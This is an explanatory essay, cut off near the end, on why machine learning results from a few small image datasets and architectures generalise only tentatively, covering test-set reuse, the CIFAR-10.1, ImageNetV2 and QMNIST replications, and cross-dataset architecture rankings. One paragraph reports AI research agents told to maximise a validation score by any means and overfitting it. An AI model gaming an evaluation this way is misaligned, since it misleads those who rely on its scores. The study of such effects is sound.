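# Why results on MNIST, CIFAR and a few architectures support only tentative conclusions in machine learning

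## What a result on two datasets and two architectures can show

Machine learning is largely an experimental field. Researchers propose a method, such as a new network design, training procedure or technique for shrinking a network, and compare it with an established one (the baseline) on a benchmark, which is a dataset or set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. In many papers, researchers make this comparison on one to three collections of small images and a few architectures (the structures of neural networks before training, including layer types, depth and width), then often state a conclusion about neural networks in general. Other researchers have since tested several of these conclusions on new test images, datasets or architectures, or at larger scale. Some of the conclusions held, some held only in a narrower form, and some failed.

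In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) trained 23,788 small image classifiers to test whether measurements from the first few passes through the training data can predict how accurate a network will become. If they can, anyone searching through thousands of settings could stop unpromising runs early and save computing time.

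A network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are random at the start of training. The network receives labelled images, a cost function measures how far its answers are from the labels, and an optimisation procedure, usually some form of gradient descent, adjusts the parameters to lower the cost. One pass through all the training images is an epoch, and Naik and colleagues used fifteen epochs for every run. The researcher chooses the hyperparameters before training, including the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. A seed fixes the random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the images, so two runs that differ only in their seed end at slightly different accuracies.

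A network can fit its training images closely and still do badly on others, so researchers report the share of images it classifies correctly in a test set that was not used for training. The test set is only a sample, so the network's error rate there is an estimate. Yadav and Bottou (2019) calculate in *Cold Case* that an error rate of about 1% on 10,000 test images has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 percentage points on either side.

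Naik and colleagues used two convolutional networks, a compact one of their own and the widely used 18-layer ResNet-18, along with a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers. A convolutional network is designed for data laid out on a grid, such as the pixels of an image. Each layer slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across its input, so it can detect the same pattern at any position. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones and respond to larger, more complex patterns. A multilayer perceptron instead connects every pixel to every unit of its first layer, so it has to learn to detect a pattern separately in each part of the image.

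They trained all three on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes. In each run they recorded the loss, the training accuracy and some statistics on the gradients and weights. They then fitted a separate prediction model (gradient-boosted trees) for each of the six combinations. These models used five epochs of measurements and four hyperparameters, and explained between 92% and 99% of the variance in final accuracy on settings held back from the start.

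The more interesting test was to apply each predictor, without refitting, to runs from another architecture or dataset. To judge the result, they used a rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two rankings agree. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of raw values. Kendall's tau takes the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. If two rankings of five models differ only by a swap of the top two, rho is 0.9 and tau is 0.8.

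A predictor fitted to ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 did poorly on the multilayer perceptron's CIFAR-10 runs. Spearman's rho between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.604. The AUC, which here is the probability that a random run from the better half receives a higher score than a random run from the worse half, was 0.716 (0.5 is guessing). That was the lowest AUC of the thirty transfers tested. On Fashion-MNIST, the same transfer from ResNet-18 to the multilayer perceptron gave a rho of 0.944 and an AUC of 0.980.

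Naik and colleagues found that early warning signs learned on ResNet-18 carry over very well to multilayer perceptrons on Fashion-MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. With only one of these datasets, they could have reported a general result that the other contradicts. They conclude that the weakness is specific to CIFAR-10, but this goes a little too far, because with one dataset on each side we can't tell which is the exception. They hypothesize that the multilayer perceptron's much lower accuracy ceiling on CIFAR-10 may be the cause.

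### The datasets

Five image datasets recur throughout this literature.

| Dataset | Training and test images | Image size in pixels | Classes | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 and 10,000 | 28 × 28, grey | 10 digits | US handwriting samples |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 and 10,000 | 28 × 28, grey | 10 kinds of clothing, shoes and bags | Zalando product photographs |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 and 10,000 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 animals and vehicles | 80 million tiny images |
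| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 and 10,000 | 32 × 32, colour | 100, in 20 groups | 80 million tiny images |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,281,167 and 100,000, plus 50,000 for validation | usually 224 × 224, colour | 1,000 | ImageNet database |

Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges had MNIST, the oldest of these datasets, ready by the summer of 1994. They built it from a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collection in which Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and high school students had written the test digits, which were substantially harder to read. As Yadav and Bottou recount, the three wanted training and test sets that resembled each other, so they mixed the two groups of writers. They also scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it. The resulting task is easy. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021),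 people recognise essentially all the digits, and the dataset had gathered over 30,000 citations in two decades.

By 2017 the best networks had passed 99.7% accuracy on MNIST. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) responded in *Fashion-MNIST* with a harder replacement, taken from the catalogue of the online retailer Zalando. It has the same format as MNIST, so researchers can switch by changing only the download address. Xiao et al. attribute MNIST's popularity to its small size, which lets people check an idea quickly, and to the helper functions for it in every major software library.

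CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both labelled subsets of a larger collection called 80 million tiny images, according to Krizhevsky, who made them with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images per class, and CIFAR-100 has 600, of which 100 are for testing.

ImageNet is much larger. The full database holds over 14 million images, according to *CAFD* (2026). It follows the noun hierarchy of WordNet, a lexical database, and crowd workers supplied most of the labels, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). When researchers say "ImageNet" they usually mean the 1,000-class subset from an annual competition that began in 2010. The exact image counts in the table above come from *probly* (2026). The organisers did not release the test labels, as *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains, and many papers report accuracy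 on the 50,000 validation images instead. At the usual resolution, one pass through the ImageNet training set involves about 1,250 times as many pixels as one pass through CIFAR-10, which largely rules out ImageNet for a group that wants to train thousands of networks, as Naik and colleagues did.

Counts of dataset use support this, though the order varies by subfield. Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren (2024), in *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited*, found MNIST in 57 of 542 articles on visualisation, one of the CIFAR datasets in 31, ImageNet in 29 and Fashion-MNIST in 18. In research on model stealing, where an attacker copies a model by sending it queries, *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) counts 38 papers with CIFAR-10, 21 with MNIST and 18 with Fashion-MNIST. Papers in that survey most often used two datasets, and almost as often four. ImageNet does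 lead in work on image augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of images. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) covers 56 papers and reports that ImageNet made up 18.56% of dataset use, CIFAR-100 11.34% and CIFAR-10 10.31%.

Research beyond small images also relies heavily on a few datasets. *DataFinder* (Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports a median of three datasets per paper in a hand-annotated sample of 392 papers. In a larger, automatically tagged collection, more than half the papers in every field examined used at least one of that field's five most popular datasets. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) found that the top 5% of computer vision datasets were used in as many papers as the other 95% combined.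 In language processing, the top 10% were used in as many papers as the rest. In neuromorphic computing, which takes its designs from the nervous system, the median paper cites a single dataset, according to *LAND* (2026). *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) found that machine learning research converged on fewer and fewer datasets from 2015 to 2020, with language processing as an exception.

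In 1992, Jaime Carbonell, then editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, was already objecting that researchers measured accuracy on the standard datasets of the day "without regard to performance on a larger external task" (quoted in *Machine Learning that Matters*, 2012). Researchers still tend not to ask whether a dataset suits their question. In *Standardness Clouds Meaning* (2024), Cech, Wegen and colleagues reviewed fifteen papers that used MNIST and found only two that analysed whether it suited their purpose. They found the papers through a Google Scholar search and do not present the sample as systematic.

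### Three meanings of "generalise"

Machine learning researchers usually say that a model generalises when it does well on new examples from the same source as its training data. The MNIST test set measures this because its makers gave the training and test sets the same mix of writers.

A trained model may also have to handle a new distribution, meaning data from a different source. Under NIST's original division, for example, a model trained on government employees' handwriting was tested on teenagers' handwriting.

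A research finding such as "method A beats method B" generalises if it remains true on datasets and architectures that nobody tested. A larger test set from the same dataset can't establish this. Testing a network on ten million new MNIST digits would measure its accuracy on MNIST very precisely, but would not show whether the method that produced the network works on photographs.

The study by Naik and colleagues raises all three questions. Their predictor did well on held-out settings of the same network and dataset, which are new examples. When they moved it to another network or dataset, which is a new distribution, it did well for some pairs and badly for others. The third question is about the finding itself, such as whether early measurements also predict the outcome of training for large language models or for runs ten times as long. Naik and colleagues say plainly that they did not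 test this.

Social scientists distinguish internal validity, the degree to which a finding is correct for the setting tested, from external validity, the degree to which it holds in other settings. The 23,788 runs and the held-back data give the result a good deal of internal validity, though not complete internal validity, because no setting was repeated with a second seed and some held-out settings were probably very close to ones already used. External validity depends on the two datasets and three architectures, and more runs on those six combinations would not improve it much.

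### Scores, rankings, mechanisms and existence claims

How much external validity a paper needs depends on what it claims.

A score, such as "this network reaches 95% on CIFAR-10", is a claim about one dataset, so results on that dataset are enough to support it. But a score on one dataset is a poor guide to scores on another. When Naik and colleagues applied their ResNet-18 predictor, fitted on CIFAR-10, to Fashion-MNIST, its forecasts of final accuracy were off by an average of 31.3 percentage points, about eight times the error of a predictor fitted on Fashion-MNIST. This is because typical accuracies on the two datasets differ.

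A ranking of two methods, or of a whole list of models, can stay the same when a change of dataset shifts every score by the same amount. The predictor that missed by 31.3 points still separated the better half of the runs from the worse half with an AUC of 0.922. It was worse at putting all the runs in order, with a Spearman's rho of only 0.519.

Claims about why an effect happens generalize furthest, because a correct explanation also lets us predict where the effect will stop. If the transfer fails on CIFAR-10 because the multilayer perceptron can't perform well there, it should also fail on other datasets where that architecture does badly, such as CIFAR-100. Testing this requires more datasets, and they have to differ in the property the explanation depends on, which here is how well the multilayer perceptron can perform.

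One example is enough to establish an existence claim, that something can happen, and to refute a claim that it never does. The CIFAR-10 result proves that a predictor can work well on the network it came from and poorly on another. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) asks whether its technique *can* generate realistic images near the boundary where a classifier's output changes, and tests it with three networks on two datasets of digits, MNIST and a set of house numbers from street photographs. That is a sensible amount of evidence that the technique can generate such images, but it would be very little evidence that it finds the weak spots of image classifiers generally. Trouble usually starts when a paper has the evidence for an existence claim but words its conclusion as a ranking or a mechanism.

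### How much each dataset, architecture and seed adds

A simple statistical model makes the cost of testing on few datasets visible. Suppose we compare methods A and B and measure A's advantage in percentage points of accuracy, on dataset d, with architecture a and seed s:

advantage = δ + u_d + v_a + e

Here δ (delta) is A's average advantage across all the datasets and architectures we care about, which is what a general claim is about. The method-by-dataset interaction, u_d, is how much A's advantage on this dataset differs from that average. Likewise, v_a is the difference due to the architecture, and e is the remaining variation, mostly from the random seed.

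Interactions between method and dataset can be large. Xiao and colleagues ran a range of older classifiers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same size and format. On MNIST, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image, scored at least 94%, while logistic regression, a linear method, scored under 92%. On Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression scored 84.2% and nearest neighbour 83.9%, so nearest neighbour's lead of more than two points became a small deficit.

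Now take D datasets, A architectures and S seeds, and run every combination. The average of all the measured advantages is our estimate of δ. Each u_d appears in that average with weight 1/D, each v_a with weight 1/A, and each e with weight 1/(D × A × S). If the terms are independent and have mean zero, the variance of the estimate is

var(u)/D + var(v)/A + var(e)/(D × A × S)

The number of seeds appears only in the last term, so running more seeds cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few datasets or architectures.

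Let the standard deviations be 1.0 point for datasets, 0.5 for architectures and 0.3 for seeds, and let the budget be twenty runs per method. Two datasets, two architectures and five seeds give a variance of 1.0/2 + 0.25/2 + 0.09/20, or 0.6295. The standard error is the square root of that, about 0.79 points. Spending the same twenty runs differently changes the figure a great deal:

| Datasets | Architectures | Seeds | Standard error (points) |
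|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.48 |

If A's true average advantage is half a point and the errors follow a normal distribution, the wrong method comes out ahead about 26% of the time under the first design and about 15% under the last. Unlimited seeds on the two-by-two design would reduce its standard error only from 0.793 to 0.791.

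Papers seldom report an error of this kind. Their error bars usually reflect only variation between seeds, which in the two-by-two design gives a standard error of 0.3 divided by the square root of 20, or 0.07 points. A measured advantage of 0.8 points is twelve times that, which is very strong evidence of an advantage on those four combinations (internal validity). For a claim about datasets and architectures in general (external validity), the standard error is about twelve times larger, so the same advantage is only one standard error from zero.

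The relative size of the terms depends on the question. Naik and colleagues also compared predictors with and without their gradient and weight statistics. Adding the statistics helped in all six combinations of dataset and architecture, raising R² (the share of variance explained) by an average of 0.025. The average gain was 0.034 on CIFAR-10 and 0.015 on Fashion-MNIST. By architecture, it was 0.045 for ResNet-18, 0.022 for the small convolutional network and 0.007 for the multilayer perceptron. Here the architecture mattered more than the dataset, so adding a few architectures would have been more useful than adding a third dataset. The consistent gains are decent evidence that the statistics would also help in a seventh combination, but we can't predict by how much.

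The failed transfer on CIFAR-10 depended on the combination of one dataset and one pair of architectures, which the model's separate terms u_d and v_a cannot represent. A term for each combination would add its own variance divided by D × A, and running more seeds would not reduce that contribution either.

A more serious difficulty is the assumption that the datasets and architectures are a random sample from some population, which nobody has defined. "All image classification problems" might include X-rays, satellite pictures and photos of supermarket shelves, but no one could state the proportions. Researchers don't sample from such a population either, but use what is small, familiar and already in the software library. The counts above show how narrow that selection is, and more papers that test on CIFAR-10 would not widen it.

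The datasets researchers choose are also related to one another. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same parent collection, and Fashion-MNIST copies the format of MNIST. A method that does well on one dataset will probably do well on related ones. Suppose the u terms of any two datasets have a correlation of 0.5. With ten datasets, the dataset part of the variance then falls from 1.0 to 0.55, slightly worse than the 0.5 that two unrelated datasets would give, and it never falls below 0.5 however many related datasets we add. Architectures have the same problem, since ResNet-18 and a small convolutional network have much in common. The formula therefore gives a lower limit on the uncertainty. How many datasets and architectures a claim needs depends on how different they are from one another, and the choice of significance test depends on this as much as on their number.

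## New test sets for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2018 researchers had been choosing methods by their scores on the same 10,000 MNIST digits for over twenty years, and on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs for almost ten. Many worried that they had gradually fitted their methods to those images. If so, a high score would not even show that a network works on new digits or photographs of the same kind, let alone on other datasets. Two teams checked this by assembling new test images and running existing models on them.

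### How a test set can wear out

A test set gives an unbiased estimate of a network's accuracy as long as nobody used it to design the network. In practice, a researcher changes a network, measures its test accuracy and keeps the change if the score goes up. Part of the gain may be real and part may be luck on the particular test images. Other researchers start from the new network and do the same. The lucky part of each gain stays in the design, so test accuracy can keep rising after accuracy on new images has stopped rising. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can happen even if no network trains on a test image.

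How quickly luck inflates test scores depends on how researchers use those scores. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess at random on a two-class task with 10,000 test images. The best will score about 51.6%, only slightly above its true accuracy of 50%. But if someone reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50%, the classifiers will agree with the test labels an average of 0.4 percentage points more often than chance. A majority vote of all 1,000 will then score about 60% on the test set but still 50% on new images.

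Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) give the general form in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. With n test images and k models chosen in advance, the largest error in any score is on the order of √(log k / n). With an adaptive strategy like the vote, it can reach the order of √(k/n), which grows far faster with k. We can't tell from theory alone which case ordinary research resembles.

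### The replications

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built CIFAR-10.1, a new test set of about 2,000 images. They drew the images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, and identified the search keywords behind each CIFAR-10 class. The most common keyword for airplanes is "stealth bomber", so a random set of airplane pictures would have been a poor match. One author selected candidate images under the original labelling instructions, and a second reviewed them. The team then sampled images in the original keyword proportions and removed near-copies of existing CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

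A year later the same team extended the work to ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). They collected 208,145 candidate photographs from Flickr, mostly from the year after the original collection ended. At least ten crowd workers saw each candidate and marked whether it showed the class. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. To create ImageNetV2, the team chose ten images for each of the 1,000 classes so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original validation images.

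MNIST's makers prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the rest were lost. Yadav and Bottou worked out the original image processing, partly from an old piece of code, and reconstructed the missing 50,000 from the NIST collection. Their version of the dataset, QMNIST, is the best controlled of the three replications because nobody had to decide again which images to include. The reconstructed digits still don't match the official ones perfectly and may be slightly harder to classify, because almost half of the official test digits came from just 48 Census Bureau employees with very clean handwriting.

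These are some of the results, from Recht and colleagues' 2019 paper and from Yadav and Bottou:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy on old test images (%) | Accuracy on new test images (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ensemble of three convolutional networks | 99.76 | 99.68 | 0.08 |
| MNIST | VGG-11 | 99.63 | 99.47 | 0.16 |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 99.59 | 99.49 | 0.10 |
| MNIST | Nearest neighbours | 97.05 | 96.81 | 0.24 |
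| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Every model lost accuracy. The 34 CIFAR-10 models dropped by 3 to 15 points, and the convolutional networks among the 67 ImageNet models dropped by roughly 11 to 14 points. The rankings hardly changed, with no CIFAR-10 model moving more than four places and no ImageNet model more than five.

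Gains on the old images also corresponded to larger gains on the new ones. Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to the old and new accuracies and found a slope of 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. A four-point lead on the old CIFAR-10 test set therefore corresponded to a lead of almost seven points on the new one. The newer models lost the least accuracy, whereas adaptive overfitting should have made them lose the most, because they had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set. Recht and colleagues concede that reuse of the test set could still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

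On MNIST the models again kept almost the same order, and the best model stayed the best. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swapped places, but they had differed by only four errors in 10,000. For the older methods, Yadav and Bottou also checked whether the best hyperparameters on the old test set were still the best on the new digits. They were for nearest neighbours and support vector machines. For a multilayer perceptron, the best hidden layer size changed from 700 units to 1,100, though all the sizes from 300 to 1,100 performed about equally well.

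### Why reuse did so little damage

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of test-set reuse directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models on five datasets. In each run they tried 30 random hyperparameter settings and selected the best one by accuracy on a separate validation set, then again by accuracy on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the CIFAR-10 scores of eight architectures by 0.08 to 0.18 points on average, less than the variation between runs with different seeds and data splits. The increase was larger on three small language tasks, up to 2.8 points.

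When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three of the five datasets, and one pair of adjacent models swapped places on each of the other two. When they tuned one model on the test set and its rivals on validation data, 18 of 40 models overtook a rival. Tuning on the test set is therefore fairly harmless to a ranking only if every model is tuned that way. They warn that their CIFAR-10 result adds little, because most of those eight architectures differ too much in performance to swap places. Random search is also a mild form of adaptation, since it chooses each setting without using the results of earlier ones.

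Competitions show a similar pattern. On Kaggle, teams see their scores on a public part of the test data, while the organisers keep another part private. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that public scores predicted the private rankings remarkably well, even in contests with thousands of teams.

There are several compatible explanations. One comes from Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, who designed a leaderboard called the Ladder that publishes a new score only when a model clearly beats the previous best. Researchers who ignore everything except clear improvements on the best score are in effect using such a leaderboard, so they get little information from the test set. The random vote above, by contrast, worked because it used the scores of all 1,000 classifiers, including the bad ones.

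Another explanation is that the models resemble one another. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. Testing many similar models therefore gives far fewer chances for a lucky score than testing the same number of independent ones.

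Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a third idea, that successful methods are too simple to encode the quirks of a test set. They had AI research agents develop models on eight datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with repeated feedback from the same validation data. A second agent then received only the training data and a description of the method in at most 32 or 64 tokens (short pieces of text), and largely reproduced the first agent's results. A description that short can hold few facts about individual images. When the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the agents overfitted, and the gains from overfitting disappeared when a second agent worked from the short description.

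These explanations also suggest where the good record might end. Many current benchmarks report several scores per model, and different ways of weighting them produce different winners. Far more submissions can then count as a record, which weakens the protection that the Ladder describes. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, simulated an attack on four benchmarks for language models. With feedback on separate tasks, the attacker finished first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the benchmark revealed only new overall records. They leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development, without a deliberate attack.

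### Why a ranking can outlast the scores

Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable order to testing all the classifiers on the same images. A network that makes 30 errors on 10,000 images has an accuracy of 99.7%, with a 95% margin of about 0.11 points either way (1.96 × √(0.003 × 0.997 / 10,000)). A second network with 25 errors scores 99.75%, well inside that margin.

However, comparing the two margins wastes information, because both networks are tested on the same images. If the sample contains many illegible digits, both networks make more errors, and the difference between their scores changes much less than the scores themselves. We can judge which network is better only from the images that exactly one of them gets wrong. Suppose the networks share 15 errors. The first then has 15 errors of its own and the second has 10. The standard error of the difference is √(15 + 10) / 10,000, or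 0.050 points. With two separate test sets it would be √(30 + 25) / 10,000, or 0.074 points.

McNemar's test makes this comparison formally. If the networks were equally good, each of the 25 disagreements would be like a fair coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 10 would happen about 42% of the time, so the p-value is 0.42, and this test set gives no good reason to prefer the second network. Many MNIST comparisons are now this close. Yadav and Bottou point out that a difference of four errors can be enough to prefer one network, but by their formula this is true only if the better network makes no error that the other avoids. Even then, an exact one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.06.

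Pairing helps much more when the difference is larger. In their example, one classifier makes 200 errors and another makes 170, with 40 errors unique to the first and 10 unique to the second. This difference would remain significant at the 95% level as one of 4,545 comparisons on the same test set. The individual error rates become too uncertain to separate the two classifiers much sooner. After only 50 experiments, the corrected interval for the first classifier's error rate is 2% plus or minus 0.5 points, which includes the second's 1.7%.

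Pairing deals with luck in the choice of images, but the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images were also harder for the models. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why this need not change the order. Give each network a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and let the probability of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

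Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers every network's accuracy but doesn't change their ranking. It also widens the gaps between good networks. If two networks score 95% and 90% and the new images reduce the quantity inside Φ by 0.5, they will score about 87% and 78%, so the gap between them grows from five points to nine.

So harder images alone could produce a slope above one. The slope is therefore weaker evidence against adaptive overfitting than it first appears, and the preserved order of the networks is better evidence. The model also assumes that a single number describes how hard an image is for every network. If whatever made the new images harder affected some architectures more than others, the order could change.

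### Why the scores fell

Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. If L_S is the error on the old test set, L_S′ the error on the new one, and L_D and L_D′ the errors on the full distributions behind them, then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first bracket is the effect of adapting to the old test set, the second is the difference between the two kinds of images, and the third is sampling error in the new set. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error is at most about one percentage point, so it can't explain an 11-point drop. The team attributed most of the drop to the second bracket, arguing that the models fail on slightly harder images.

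Their main evidence is two alternative ImageNet test sets drawn from the same Flickr candidates. When they took only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set, instead of 11.8. When they took the most frequently selected images in each class, it was 2.1 points higher. All three new sets contain correctly labelled photographs, but average accuracy varies by nearly 14 points among them.

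The difference between old and new images is hard to detect. On CIFAR-10, nine graduate students labelled the images that the models found hardest and did about equally well on the old and the new ones. Networks trained to tell old images from new were right at most 53.1% of the time.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that much of the ImageNet drop came from the matching procedure. With about ten workers per image, a measured selection frequency is noisy. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, while the Flickr candidates were of mixed quality. So when a Flickr image and an ImageNet image both score 0.75, the Flickr image's score is more likely to be too high and the ImageNet image's score is more likely to be too low.

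They compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If someone tosses every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that land heads each time, the two groups will have identical records, but their next tosses will differ. Nobody can detect the mistake from the records used for matching, so Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although in the first measurements it had been slightly higher for ImageNetV2. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

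Both teams attribute most of the drop to how the images were selected, not to adaptive overfitting, but they draw different conclusions about the networks. Engstrom and colleagues argue that a more faithful replication would have produced a much smaller drop, and that the 11.7 points therefore overstate how badly ImageNet models handle new images of the same kind. Their correction applies to ImageNetV2 but not to the CIFAR-10 replication, which matched keywords instead of selection frequencies.

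### Near-duplicates and wrong labels

Some test images aren't really new to a network. Recht and colleagues found that about 800 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are near-duplicates of other CIFAR-10 images, showing the same object in the same pose with slightly different zoom, colour or position. Most classifiers get 99% to 100% of these right. Removing them lowers the score of a network with 93% accuracy to about 92.4%, so duplicates explain little of the eight-point drop.

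The duplicates also have little effect on most comparisons. If two networks get every duplicate right, a lead of 0.50 points on the full test set becomes 0.54 points without them. Duplicates can distort a comparison more when one method memorises its training images better than another. If one method gets all the duplicates right and the other gets 97% of them, the first gains 0.24 points on the full test set, which is more than the gap between several neighbouring models near the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking.

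If two networks both recognise a mislabelled image correctly, both are marked wrong, which lowers their scores but does not change the difference between them. If only one recognises it and the other gives the same wrong label as the test set, the correct answer is counted as the error. In the earlier example, the networks made 30 and 25 errors, and only the first failed on 15 of the images. If three of those 15 have wrong labels of this kind, correcting them gives the first network 27 errors and the second 28, so three wrong labels in 10,000 are enough to reverse the order. McNemar's test would not detect this, because it assumes the labels are correct. Ambiguous classes cause the same problem. In the ImageNet replication, crowd workers often confused the class "nail", meaning the metal fastener, with fingernails.

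### Limits of a new sample

All three replications kept the original classes and took their images from the same or very similar sources. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models were still trained on the original training sets, and almost all were convolutional networks from before 2019. The replications therefore test whether a result holds under similar conditions, and they leave the method-by-dataset interaction (u_d in the earlier model) almost unchanged.

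The reassuring record on test-set reuse may not extend to other fields. In research on recognising human activities from wearable sensors, the datasets are smaller and more varied, and researchers design new architectures around results on the same public data. According to *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for that field, no known study has measured how much those architectures overfit their benchmarks. Even for photographs, ImageNetV2 ranks models only on Flickr pictures in the same 1,000 classes, so researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset of similar size with deliberately different content.

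## Whether the best architecture on one image dataset is best on another

New test images of the same kind hardly changed the ranking of existing models. A different dataset is a harder test because it can change the subject of the images, the number of classes and the amount of training data at once. Two studies trained networks from scratch on other datasets and reached opposite conclusions. In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) found that on some datasets the networks with the best ImageNet scores tended to do worse than the rest. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) found that nine well-known networks kept exactly the same order on a dataset built to be unlike ImageNet.

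Both results can be correct, because the studies compared different networks, trained them differently and mostly used different datasets. It is hard to work out which of these differences matter.

### Five hundred random designs

Tuggener and colleagues compared 500 convolutional architectures instead of a few famous ones. Each network has four stages, and each stage is a series of identical blocks of layers. The main settings are the number of blocks in a stage (its depth) and the number of filters that work in parallel (its width). They drew these settings at random and kept only networks that needed between 360 and 400 million arithmetic operations per image, about a thirtieth of what ResNet-152 needs.

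They trained all 500 networks on ImageNet and eight other datasets, using one basic recipe and 10 to 30 epochs depending on the dataset. They then calculated Spearman's rho between the networks' errors on ImageNet and their errors on each of the other eight.

| Dataset | Subject | Images | Classes | Image width (pixels) | Rank correlation with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | beetles in a museum collection | 63,000 | 291 | 296 | 0.97 |
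| HAM10000 | skin lesions | 10,000 | 7 | 296 | 0.52 |
| MLC2008 | coral reefs | 43,000 | 9 | 312 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | everyday objects | 60,000 | 100 | 32 | 0.48 |
| Concrete | walls with and without cracks | 40,000 | 2 | 227 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 60,000 | 10 | 32 | −0.10 |
| Natural | outdoor scenes | 25,000 | 6 | 150 | −0.38 |
| Powerline | views with and without power lines | 8,000 | 2 | 128 | −0.44 |

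The ImageNet ranking carries over almost perfectly to beetles, which look nothing like most ImageNet photographs, but not to CIFAR-10, which shows similar objects. In these results, then, visual resemblance is a poor predictor of whether a ranking carries over. The zero for Concrete arises because the dataset is saturated. Every network's error is between 0% and 0.5%, so there is hardly any difference to rank.

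Tuggener and colleagues conclude from the three negative correlations that choosing an architecture on ImageNet is worse than choosing one at random for those datasets. That is fair for Powerline and Natural but a little strong for CIFAR-10. With 500 networks, CIFAR-10's correlation of −0.10 is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, so it is probably not chance, but it is so weak that the ImageNet score gives almost no information about performance on CIFAR-10.

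Much of the difference between the best architectures for each dataset is in depth. The best networks on ImageNet had at least ten blocks in total. On Powerline, Natural and CIFAR-100, the best had fewer than ten, and error rose as networks got deeper. The effect of width was more consistent, since wider networks did better on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

### The number of classes

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ mainly in their number of classes, yet the correlation with ImageNet is −0.10 for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100. Insects, the dataset closest to ImageNet in the table, also has the most classes.

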